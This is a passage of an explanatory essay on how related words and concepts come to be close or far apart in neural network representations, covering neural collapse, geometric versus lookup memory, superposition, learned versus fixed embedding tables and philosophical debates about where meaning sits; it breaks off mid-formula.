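In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens to image classifiers when training continues long after they classify every training image correctly. The final-layer vectors of all images with the same label converge on a single vector. The vectors for different labels become equally long and equally far apart. They named this state neural collapse. With K labels, and with the overall average subtracted, the cosine between any two labels is

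−1/(K − 1)

The angle between any two labels is 120 degrees when there are three labels and about 98 degrees when there are eight, so cars end up as far from trucks as from dogs.

The arrangement does not reflect meaning because the labels carry no information about it. If the correct label is "truck", the loss penalizes "car" and "dog" equally. For vectors of a fixed length, the loss is lowest when the logits of all the wrong labels are equally low. If we treat each possible next token as a label, the theory predicts that the vectors for long contexts with different next tokens will also end up equally far apart.

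*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and next-token prediction meets none of them. The number of labels should be at most one more than the number of dimensions, but vocabularies are far larger than that. Each label should have equally many examples, but some tokens are much more common than others. Similar inputs should have the same label, but in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, about a quarter of the sequences that begin with "Once upon a time" don't continue with a comma. Training should continue towards zero loss, but most language models go through their training text only a few times.

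### Meaning first, labels later

*Structure Before Collapse* studies the puzzle with an artificial language about colours and shapes. Each context has three tokens: a number that occurs in no other context, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". The correct next token names both the colour and the shape, which in this example is "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible next tokens, and there are 800 contexts. To the model, "red circle" and "red square" are two different labels, and nothing in the labels themselves connects them.

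The researchers trained transformers on this language and computed the dot product of the final-layer vectors for every pair of contexts. They compared the results with two reference tables, one based on meaning and one on neural collapse.

| Pair of contexts | Similarity by meaning | Similarity after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour and same shape | 2 | 1 |
| Same colour or same shape, but not both | 1 | 0 |
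| Neither | 0 | 0 |

After 30 passes through the data, the vectors in the largest model, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, resembled the table based on meaning. In some models the correlation with that table came close to 1. It later declined, and by 10,000 passes the vectors had moved towards the collapsed arrangement. Contexts with the same next token are similar in both tables, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those pairs and found that the semantic structure still rose and fell.

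The larger models showed both the early structure and the later collapse more strongly. This means a lack of space doesn't explain the early structure, because if it did, small models would show it most.

The second artificial language has simple sentences in which the subject and verb classes together determine the object's class, and some verb classes are much more common than others. The third uses brackets to mark a tree, and the position of words in the tree determines which earlier word sets the category of the next one. In both languages, semantic structure appeared early and weakened later, but the collapse was less complete than in the first language. In the tree language, traces of the categories were still visible after 10,000 passes, and models with 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of them than wider models did.

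The collapsed pattern was generally strongest near the output. In the colour and shape language, semantic structure could persist in the early and middle layers while the last layer was losing it. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns at once. A collapsed final layer therefore doesn't mean that the whole model has lost the structure.

### Why shared tokens pull contexts together

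*Structure Before Collapse* also includes a model simple enough for the researchers to calculate its first training step. The model gives each input token a vector, adds up the vectors in a context and scales the sum to length one. The unembeddings start equally far apart and stay fixed.

Suppose there are five contexts for each of the eight labels, as in one of the paper's simulations. The vector for "red" occurs in the contexts of all four red shapes, so the first step moves it towards the unembeddings of all four. The vector for "circle" moves towards "red circle" and "blue circle". The unique number moves only towards its own context's label. Together these changes move a red-circle context in the direction

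11 × "red circle" + 5 × ("red square" + "red triangle" + "red star" + "blue circle")

where each name stands for an unembedding. The 11 consists of five from "red", five from "circle" and one from the number. From this we can calculate the cosine between the movements of two contexts.

| A red-circle context compared with | Cosine of their first movements | Cosine after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| a red square | 0.40 | −0.14 |
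| a blue circle | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| a blue square | −0.70 | −0.14 |

The representations of contexts that share a colour start moving in similar directions even though their next tokens differ, because the network uses the same vector for "red" every time.

The structure can fade because the unique numbers let training move each context independently of the others, so it can eventually reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. The paper proves that if gradient descent reaches that minimum, the arrangement is collapsed. The collapse depends on scaling the vectors to length one. Without that scaling, the semantic arrangement remains even at the end of training.

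### Whether language models train long enough to collapse

The experiments in *Structure Before Collapse* ran for up to 10,000 passes over small sets of contexts. A large language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so its training may stop while the semantic structure is still strong. Closeness would then depend on when training ends. The paper leaves open whether the same stages occur when every example is new. It notes that the first few words of a text do recur with different continuations, which might help a model start learning semantic structure.

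Wu and Papyan looked for signs of collapse in 230 models trained on TinyStories, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. As the models got larger and trained for longer, contexts with the same next token moved closer together relative to the distances between tokens. The average vectors for the next tokens also spread more evenly over the sphere. They couldn't become equally far apart, because there were 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions. Larger models had less overlap on average, but the overlap varied more between pairs of tokens, so it may have become concentrated in certain pairs.

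These changes accompanied better predictions on new text. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, how evenly the vectors were spread accounted for about 49% of the variation in validation loss. This is a correlation in one small architecture, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that models predict better the more they cluster their vectors.

Larger models also go through phases. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the representations effectively use in OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. The number dropped sharply, rose while the models' memorisation of short word sequences peaked, and then fell again. The early drop, sometimes called a collapse, differs from neural collapse, which happens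 at the end of training and separates labels as far as possible. The measurements don't show whether related contexts were close together, so they neither confirm nor rule out the sequence found in the artificial languages.

### Two ways to memorise a network

In the colour and shape language, contexts become similar because they contain the same tokens. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a case where the inputs share no tokens. They trained models to memorise which items in a network are linked. Each item is a single token with its own random starting vector, and each training example is one link.

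A model can store the links in two ways. In associative memory, the items keep unrelated embeddings and a separate matrix W works as a lookup table. With Φ(u) for the embedding of item u, the score for v as the neighbour of u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all linked pairs (a, b)

If the embeddings have length one and are at right angles to each other, the score is 1 for linked pairs and 0 for all others. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves contain the links, and the score is simply

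Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The two kinds of memory differ most for items that never occur together. Suppose twelve items form a ring and the training data contain only pairs of neighbours. A geometric memory could place the items 30 degrees apart on a circle.

| Steps apart in the ring | Score in associative memory | Score in geometric memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |

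The geometric scores also rank pairs that the model has never seen. But each item scores highest with itself, a weakness that deeper networks can correct in their other layers.

To see which kind of memory a model uses, the researchers chose a task that should be very hard with a lookup table. In a path-star network, many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central item. The model learns all the individual links, in both directions, and trains on some complete paths. It is then given the last item of a path it hasn't trained on and has to name the first item after the centre. With a lookup table, it would have to go back along the path one link at a time, without writing down any intermediate steps. The time needed to learn to chain these lookups should grow exponentially with the length of the path.

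The models succeeded on networks with as many as 50,000 items, in some cases with 100% accuracy, and on paths of up to ten steps, even when their only path-finding training was on the first item of a path. The results held for transformers and for Mamba, a different type of sequence model. The models may have succeeded because their embeddings placed the last item of a path closer to the first item of the same path than to those of other paths, so that finding the right path takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups.

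### Explanations that don't work

Both kinds of memory fit the training data, so something other than the data has to favour geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Practising whole paths forces the model to learn the overall structure. | The geometry also appeared in models trained only on individual links. |
| The network has no room for a lookup table. | When the researchers froze the random embeddings, the same small networks memorised the links by lookup. Geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout. |
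| Gradient descent finds geometry more easily. | On a tiny path-star network, a lookup table formed in two training steps and the geometry took about 100. |
| Geometry is the more compact solution. | For rings and path-stars, a lookup table is at most twice as complex, measured in bits or by the size of the weights. |

The evidence against the third explanation is the most surprising, because the models learned a lookup table before they developed a geometry. The order was reversed in the colour and shape language, where the semantic structure came first. The inputs explain at least part of the difference. Red contexts share a token, so the first training step moves them together. Two items at opposite ends of a path share nothing, so the model can connect them only through a chain of links.

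The answer to the fourth explanation is less decisive. A factor of two is small, but it may be enough to decide between two solutions that fit equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that the two kinds of memory are equally complex when the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, and leave open whether geometric memory would be simpler by a subtler measure.

### Spectral bias

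Researchers looked for the source of the geometry by studying a network that has no layers between its embeddings and its output and uses one table for both. This network can't store an ordinary lookup table. It learned mainly the broadest patterns in the graph of links, a tendency called spectral bias.

The ring shows why broad patterns contain information about distant items. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. As with the months, its eigenvectors are waves around the ring. A wave that goes round once has an eigenvalue of 1.73, and one that goes round twice has an eigenvalue of 1. The fifth power of A counts the five-step routes between items, and its eigenvalues are the fifth powers of A's. The first wave's eigenvalue is then about 16 times the second's. A model that keeps the waves that go round only a few times and drops the others therefore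 keeps what matters over long distances.

Earlier theories attributed this preference to too few dimensions, a penalty on the weights, or training on links several steps long. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it without any of these, in a model with 100 dimensions and far fewer items. In their account, each training step multiplies the embeddings by a table of coefficients that depends on the current prediction errors. Training gradually removes the finer patterns from the embeddings, while the coefficients for the broad patterns shrink to zero, so the updates stop with only broad patterns left. They support this account with experiments and a partial proof.

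*How Cross-Entropy Shapes Representation Geometry* explains rings more fully and calls the effect "neither surprising nor mysterious". In its small model, when input and output share one embedding table (weight tying), the embeddings settle into two dimensions and recover the ring. With separate tables, the vectors keep growing, and the number of dimensions they use increases with the number of items. A simple ring in this model therefore depends on weight tying, which many large language models don't use.

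With separate tables, training can even push neighbours apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes found a zigzag, in which linked items were far apart and items two steps apart were close. In the ring of twelve, the zigzag is a wave that changes sign from each item to the next, with an eigenvalue of −2. It helps the model by lowering each item's score with itself. When the researchers added links from each item to itself, the zigzag usually disappeared. So a model can store the links in an orderly geometry in which related items aren't close by cosine.

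### Cases where no geometry appears

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found that models often memorise a network without any such geometry. They trained small transformers to predict a successor of each item in networks of 60 items, then compared the distances between final-layer vectors with the number of steps between the items.

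| Network | Correlation between vector distance and number of steps |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Random network with three links per item | 0.33 |
| Small-world network (mostly local links, with some random shortcuts) | 0.63 |

All the models had learned the links almost perfectly. The chain's vectors were close to neural collapse. For each pair of items, Reddy and colleagues divided the distance between the vectors by the number of steps between the items, then took the ratio of the largest value to the smallest. This ratio was about 64, compared with 59 if all the vectors were equally far apart.

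We would expect this from the task. The links in the chain and the ring went in one direction, so each item had a single successor that no other item shared. Items in the other two networks had several successors and shared some of them. Reddy and colleagues instead explain the result by symmetry. In a ring, any item could trade places with any other, so many arrangements work equally well, whereas the shortcuts in a small-world network make the items less interchangeable. As a check, they also trained all the networks with links in both directions, and they don't regard direction as the main cause.

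The results conflict with those of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, who found a geometry in small rings. One difference is that they looked mainly at the token embeddings, while the correlations above are for the final layer, where neural collapse is strongest.

### What remains unexplained for transformers

The analysis of spectral bias covers a network that can't use a lookup table, so it can't explain why a transformer, which can use one, learns a geometry. The transformers' geometries were also less tidy than the simple network's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias but mix the geometry with some lookup. They don't yet have a way to separate the two kinds of memory inside a deep network.

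It is also unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary text, because the networks were artificial, each item was a single token, and the models were small to mid-sized. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) moves closer to real facts. In its theory, the embedding of a subject is the sum of vectors for its attributes, and a feedforward layer selects the attribute needed to answer a question. If "Austria" and "Germany" each had three attributes and shared only their language, and the attribute vectors were equally long and at right angles, the two embeddings would have a cosine similarity of 1/3 because both include the vector for that language. The theory describes how a transformer could store facts geometrically, but it does not explain why training would produce this rather than a lookup table.

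### Limited width and weight decay

Most language models have limited width and are trained with weight decay, two pressures that Noroozizadeh and colleagues deliberately removed. A model with 4,096 dimensions and Llama 3's vocabulary has about 31 tokens for every dimension, and it must also represent many other features. It can fit them all by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, where activating one feature partly activates the others that overlap with it.

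Earlier work treated interference mostly as noise, which a network should reduce by keeping features as far apart as possible. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that it can help when features tend to occur together. They trained networks to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to reconstruct the list. With w_i for the vector of word i, and f_i equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, the reconstruction is

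ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The sum is the interference from other words. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and b_i is an adjustable constant.

If "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together, one dimension could represent both, with a weight of 0.71 for each word. When both are present, each contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed as 1. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own dimension and a vector of length one. Weight decay therefore favours the shared direction. In general, projecting d features onto m dimensions needs squared weights that add up to m, whereas keeping every feature at length one needs a total of d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and 10,000.

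With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning into groups such as names, sports and verbs. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. In a smaller test with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, and those with twelve placed them all at right angles.

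This seems to conflict with the colour and shape experiments, where larger models had more semantic structure, but the training tasks differ. Prieto and colleagues' network has to reconstruct every word separately, so with enough width the best solution gives each word its own direction. A next-token predictor doesn't have to reconstruct its input. The reconstruction results show that limited width and weight decay can bring word representations close together, but not that this closeness always requires them in language models.

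Researchers have also found structure that correlations can't explain. They trained a network on the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network's representations arranged the cities as on a map, although no pair of cities appeared together more often than any other. Comparing coordinates is an easy way to do this task, so the structure here comes from the computation the network performs.

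### An earlier argument about directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent favours orderly structure, but they studied direction rather than distance. They wanted to explain why the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In their model of language, each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of these and leaves the others open.

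One part of the explanation relies on the statistics of text. If changing a concept alters the log odds of two tokens by the same amount in every relevant context, then the steps for that concept must be parallel, at least in the directions those contexts use. The other part relies on gradient descent. When a context settles a concept, some tokens become impossible, so training keeps lengthening certain vectors without reaching a minimum. The direction in which they grow depends on the optimiser.

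A small example shows how this makes steps parallel. Suppose the steps for two word pairs start as (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, and the relevant contexts have the fixed vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each training update increases only the first coordinate of both steps. When that coordinate reaches 3, the steps are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. When it reaches 10, their cosine is 0.98. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues use, reaching 3 takes roughly 100 updates and reaching 10 takes roughly 110,000.

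Jiang and colleagues proved that the cosine approaches 1 in the limit for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1. In LLaMA-2, matching directions for contexts and tokens were more similar than non-matching ones, but much less similar than in the simulations. They describe linear structure as a "by-product" of how the model learns conditional probabilities. But parallel steps don't require closeness, since "king" and "queen" could be far apart and still differ in the same direction as "man" and "woman".

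### What "favoured by the optimiser" means

The claim that gradient descent finds structure the loss does not require has several meanings. In the colour and shape language, gradient descent favours semantic structure only in that the models learn it first, and further training removes it. In the path-star networks, the models keep moving towards a geometry after they have found a lookup table that also works. In Jiang and colleagues' work, the vectors approach a direction but never reach it. With weight decay, the preference comes from a penalty that developers add, so it is more a second training goal than a bias of gradient descent.

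The structure in each of these cases also depends on the architecture, and the same optimiser can favour closeness in one architecture and distance in another. The first training step brings red contexts together because the network uses one vector for "red", and a ring can turn into a zigzag when the network has two tables instead of one.

The path-star experiments come closest to the direct test, which is to make both kinds of solution available and see which one training produces. They show that a network can develop a geometry even when the task, the number of dimensions and weight decay don't force it to. None of the experiments makes that comparison in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Such a model combines shared next words, shared input tokens, limited width and weight decay, and each of these could bring related words together even if gradient descent had no bias toward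 geometry.

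## Whether meaning sits in the input embeddings or in the layers

Related words are close together both in the input embeddings and in the activations of the layers above them, so a model could store a word's meaning in either place. To decide which, we need a criterion for where meaning is located.

### What it takes for meaning to have a location

A supermarket till reads the barcode on a tin of tomatoes and charges €2. If someone sticks the barcode from a jar of caviar on the tin, the till charges €60, even though neither barcode contains a price. The till uses the barcode to look up the price in the shop's database.

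Claims about where a model keeps a property, such as whether a word names an animal, rely on one or more of these criteria:

- A probe can read the property from the vectors there.
- Changing the vectors there changes what the model does.
- The vectors there are enough, and the model doesn't have to learn anything elsewhere.

The barcode meets only the criterion about changing behaviour. A probe trained on the barcodes of some products couldn't predict the prices of others, and the till can't charge anything without the database. So editing a vector may change a model's behaviour even if the vector has no meaning of its own.

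### Meaning as a position in a space

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that meaning in a neural network is position in a state space with one dimension for each neuron. Two concepts are similar, on this view, if their activation vectors are close. According to Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), this would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why they recognise a word faster after seeing a related one.

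In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the view that a concept is a position in a space. On this view, two people can share a concept only if they have the same space, so the dimensions of their spaces must mean the same thing. But sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Language models have the same problem, because the first dimension of GPT-2's space has no particular connection to the first dimension of Llama 3's.

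Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can ignore the dimensions and compare only the distances between points. Suppose two networks represent the same three words:

| | Network with two neurons | Network with three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| wolf | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| lamp | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) |

The distances from dog to wolf, dog to lamp and wolf to lamp are 1, 3 and 3.16 in the first network and 2, 6 and 6.32 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, so by this measure the networks represent the words in the same way.

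To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into five categories, such as red and green. They compared networks with 3 to 10 hidden neurons that received the samples in the same numerical code. The distances between hidden activations in one network correlated with those in another at 0.93 on average. These distances correlated with the distances between the inputs at only 0.23, so the hidden layer had not simply copied its input.

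The evidence is weaker for networks with different input codes, which stood in for different sense organs. Correlations were above 0.8 for three codes, but the inputs in those codes already resembled each other. A fourth code numbered the samples, and in the second experiment networks using it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the others. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this low correlation mostly to shorter training. The shared labels may also explain some of the agreement, because any network that groups its activations into the same five categories will have a similar pattern of distances.

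Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that the method compares patterns of neural activity, and someone still has to show that similar patterns have similar meanings. They also asked how to compare concepts between people who know different things. For example, how similar are our concepts of Nebraska if you know how far it is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara? The colour networks didn't differ in this way because they all learned from the same samples. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that such simulations can't answer the question.

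Another of their objections is that similarity alone can't explain what makes a sentence true. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a sentence can be true of one and false of the other. Likewise, "Monday" and "Tuesday" may have similar vectors, but a shop that closes on Monday may open on Tuesday.

The next-token loss also doesn't determine cosines, since two models can make identical predictions with different cosines. If cosines determined content, the same text would have different meanings in the two models, even though they behave identically. Anyone who finds that implausible needs a measure of distance that the predictions determine.

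Despite these objections, the idea has spread. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, apply it to brain regions, treating each neuron as a dimension and each object a person sees as a point. They hold that the geometry of these points defines the representation.

Khatir and colleagues similarly compared the input tables of language models. For each token shared by two models, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were the same in both. Between a Llama 3 model and a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters each, 66% of a token's three nearest neighbours and 53% of its 50 nearest matched. Two random tables would have almost no overlap. Some of the matches probably reflect spelling, since "dogs" and "Dog" are likely neighbours of "dog" in any model.

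### Whether language models have meanings at all

Some philosophers and linguists would reject the question of where meaning sits because they think language models have no meanings. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions in this debate.

| Position | What a language model has |
|---|---|
| Syntax only | Patterns of word forms, without meaning |
| Inference only | Relations between words, for example that a car is a vehicle, but no reference to actual cars |
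| Reference through structure | Both, because the arrangement of its vectors matches the arrangement of things |
| Reference through communication | Both, because its words come from people who used them to refer to things |
| Reference in chatbots only | Relations between words, and reference only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that models have reference through both structure and communication. Structure would matter more for colours, and communication for proper names. One problem with the chatbots-only position is that if a model were already so good at dialogue that feedback changed none of its weights, the chatbot would understand language but an identical file from the day before would not. Another problem arises if communication alone is enough, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would then be credited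 with understanding.

If "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because of a chain of speakers reaching back to ancient Greece, then neither the input table nor the layers contain that reference. We can, however, look inside a model for information about relations between words. Supporters of every position except the first accept that models have this information, and Søgaard suspects that supporters of the first would too if pressed.

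One of the philosopher Nicholas Shea's conditions for structure to count as meaning is that the system uses it. Søgaard thinks language models meet this condition and writes that they use cosine distances directly to draw inferences. This overstates what they do, because the layers multiply vectors by weights and don't have to compute a cosine between two words. Experiments that alter the geometry could test whether the models depend on it in some other way.

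### What the input table contains

Input tables contain a lot of information about words beyond the groups of names, places and numbers that Khatir and colleagues found. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared Gemma 3's input table with a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they averaged the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites to get a direction, then measured the cosine between that direction and the vector of each of 301 words. Across 28 scales, the correlation between these cosines and the human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

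The scales also overlapped in similar ways in the model and in people's ratings. Three dimensions accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the model's scores on all 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. The most important dimension ran from bad to good, as it did in the survey. Applying whitening, the transformation that Park and colleagues use, reduced the correlation with human ratings by about a fifth. Whitening therefore seems to remove some overlap that reflects how people think about words.

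Gemma 3 uses one table for input and output, so this structure could partly come from the table's role in predicting words. But somewhat weaker versions also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which have separate tables.

Kozlowski and colleagues then edited the embedding table, moving a word's vector along one scale and asking the model about the word's place on another. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". These side effects were larger when the two scales pointed in more similar directions. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. The layers above the table must therefore be responding to the vector's direction, and not just using the vector to identify the token, as a scanner uses a barcode to identify a product.

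Khatir and colleagues edited whole groups of words, replacing the vectors of Indian and Pakistani names with random draws around the group's average. In four Albert and T5 models, a fairness score rose from 0.24–0.28 to 0.72–0.76, while accuracy at labelling parts of speech fell by at most two points. The fairness result is hard to interpret because the scores before and after the edit add up to exactly 1 in every model, so they may be shares from a direct comparison of the two versions rather than separate measurements.

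### Replacing the table with fixed codes

The table contains meaning, and edits to it affect the model. To test whether a model needs the table, Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, replaced it with fixed binary codes. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens, so 16 binary digits were enough to give each one a different code. Token 5, for instance, gets a code that starts 1, 0, 1 and continues with zeros. The model repeats the code 128 times to fill its 2,048 dimensions. Training never changes these input vectors, so it can't move the vectors of related words closer together.

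Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion next-token predictions each. One had an ordinary learned embedding table, and the other four used versions of the fixed codes. The results table shows their accuracy in per cent on three tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. In HellaSwag, it has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and in PIQA, the better of two solutions to a practical problem.

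| Input vectors | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 47.7 | 57.8 | 72.7 |
| Fixed codes | 42.8 | 52.4 | 70.5 |
| Fixed codes with the digits scrambled | 42.3 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| Fixed codes and one extra layer | 42.9 | 52.9 | 70.5 |
| Fixed codes scaled to equal length | 44.5 | 53.3 | 71.5 |
| Guessing | near 0 | 25 | 50 |

The learned table helps, since the model that had one did best on all three tests, but these abilities don't require it, since the other models also scored far above chance. A model can hardly guess the last word of so many passages without information about what words mean, and the fixed codes contain almost none. They could hint at how common a word is, since tokenisers often give common tokens lower numbers. But scrambling the digits, which would make such a hint much harder to use, lowered the LAMBADA score by only half a point.

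This is close to the test based on Sober's sieve, in which we prevent related vectors from moving together and see whether predictions get worse. Predictions did get worse. On text from Wikipedia, the model with plain fixed codes had a perplexity of 18.6 per word, compared with 16.5 for the model with a learned table. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.12 per word. The model with a learned table reached 18.5 halfway through training, whereas the fixed-code model with an extra layer needed the full 100 billion predictions to reach 18.7. By that measure, the learned table cut the training needed by about half.

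The loss of closeness explains only part of this gap. Plain codes differ in length and are far longer than ordinary starting embeddings. Bochkov found that correcting this recovered 1.8 of the 5 points lost on LAMBADA. Using fixed codes also leaves the model with fewer trainable weights, but adding a layer that restored about two thirds of them barely helped on LAMBADA. Finally, the codes occupy only 16 of the 2,048 dimensions. Testing a table of fixed random vectors that use all the dimensions would show how much this matters, but Bochkov has not yet done so.

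Each large model was trained only once, so small differences between the fixed-code versions could be due to chance. In a separate study with models of about half a billion parameters and three runs for each kind of input, the fixed codes had slightly better perplexity than the learned table (2.36 against 2.44), but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

The experiment shows that a model can work without meaning in its input table, but ordinary models may still store it there. The early layers of a fixed-code model may also rebuild something like an embedding table from the codes. The unembeddings remained trainable in all five models, so they could hold some of the meaning too.

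### An earlier experiment with pictures of characters

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, had made the stronger claim that models with fixed input vectors reason better than models with learned ones. Each token's fixed vector came from a picture of its characters, shrunk to a standard size and compressed. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one model with fixed vectors scored 22.3%, while its counterpart with a learned table scored 11.4%. Bochkov attributed the difference to "representational interference", meaning that a learned table has to store both a token's form and its meaning, and stores neither well.

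MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Both models scored below that, and lack of knowledge alone shouldn't put a model much below chance. The answer format or the scoring may have lowered the results, so the gap between the models is not evidence of better reasoning. In the 2026 experiment, all five models scored close to 25% on MMLU, and the model with the learned table scored higher than the others on most of the tests that could distinguish them.

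The earlier experiment does support the weaker claim that a model can learn from fixed inputs, because the two models' training losses followed nearly identical curves. But binary codes are a stricter test, because pictures preserve some information about spelling, and words that share most of their letters, such as "cat" and "cats", can have related meanings.

### Training only the tables

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, ran almost the opposite experiment. They kept all the layers at their random starting weights and trained only the input embeddings, position embeddings and unembeddings. If a model trained this way can do a task, the task doesn't require any learning in the layers.

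| Task | Only the tables trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers on a "clock" of 199 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the value that goes with a marker in a list | 100% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 92% |
| Memorising random associations | 4.5% | 80.5% |
| Predicting children's stories (loss, lower is better) | 2.64 | 1.35 |

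A wide random network already contains many possible computations, and Zhong and Andreas argue that training finds embeddings that steer the input towards a useful one. The perfect scores on the first four tasks therefore don't mean that the embeddings do the calculations. Width matters because a narrow network has fewer computations to choose from. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, accuracy on the clock task fell to 1.3%, whereas a fully trained 16-dimensional model reached 97%.

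The embeddings learned on the clock task formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models. The layers stayed fixed during training, so the embeddings must have adapted to what the layers could already compute. The geometry of input embeddings can therefore depend on the layers above them as well as on the training data.

Language was much harder. A loss of 2.64 corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.35 corresponds to about 26%. The model wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. It had about 10 million trainable weights, but a fully trained model with 0.7 million did about as well. On the memorisation task, the tables stored 0.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.9 in a fully trained model, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the whole difference.

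The experiments suggest that the layers matter more for language than the input table. A model without a learned input table loses a few points on most tests, while one without learned layers can hardly memorise anything and struggles to write a coherent story. The comparison is rough because the models differ greatly in size and training data.

### From the table to the output

Some meanings can't be in the input embedding table. It has one vector for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money. It may have no vector for an unusually spelled word such as "wRiTe", an example from Bochkov's 2025 paper. A tokeniser may split this word into single letters, which the layers then have to combine.

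The origin of a property is harder to identify when the embedding table and the layers both contain it. The residual stream starts from the input embedding, so a probe at layer 20 may be detecting something that was already in the table.

Researchers can check for this by training a second probe on the input embeddings and comparing the two probes. The check would be easier in a model whose input embeddings were fixed codes. If a probe on that model's activations could recognise animals that were not in the probe's training data, the layers must have supplied the information, because the codes don't contain it.

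Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variance lay in the ten strongest directions in four-layer models trained on the children's stories. In the fully trained model, the share fell from 30% in the embeddings to 18% after the last layer. In the model with random layers, it fell from 43% to about 32%. Trained layers therefore spread the variance over more directions, as we might expect if they add information about context, although the measurement doesn't show what that information is.

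Activations closer to the output have more to do with the next token, and other information about meaning can fade, as it did in the last layer in the colour and shape experiments. For example, "Two plus two equals" and "The number of legs on a dog is" can both continue with "four". If each possible next token had the same probability after one prompt as after the other, a model at the lowest possible loss would have to give both prompts the same context vector, but its earlier layers could still represent the arithmetic and the dog differently.

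## Neurons, directions and curved surfaces as carriers of concepts

Much of a language model's representation of meaning seems to come from its trained layers. A single activation vector can have thousands of entries, and it holds information about the topic, the grammar and the likely next word at once. A concept such as "Monday" might correspond to one neuron, to a direction in activation space or to a position on a curve. Researchers disagree about which of these describes language models best, and two concepts can be close in one of these senses and far apart in another.

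### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two rules that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. One is that concepts combine by addition, so the activation for feedback in an informal style contains the vector for "feedback" plus the vector for "informal writing style". The other is that a vector's length reflects how intense the concept is, or perhaps how confident the model is that it applies. A text that may or may not be about Monday contributes a shorter "Monday" vector than one that clearly is. An activation h is then a sum

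h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

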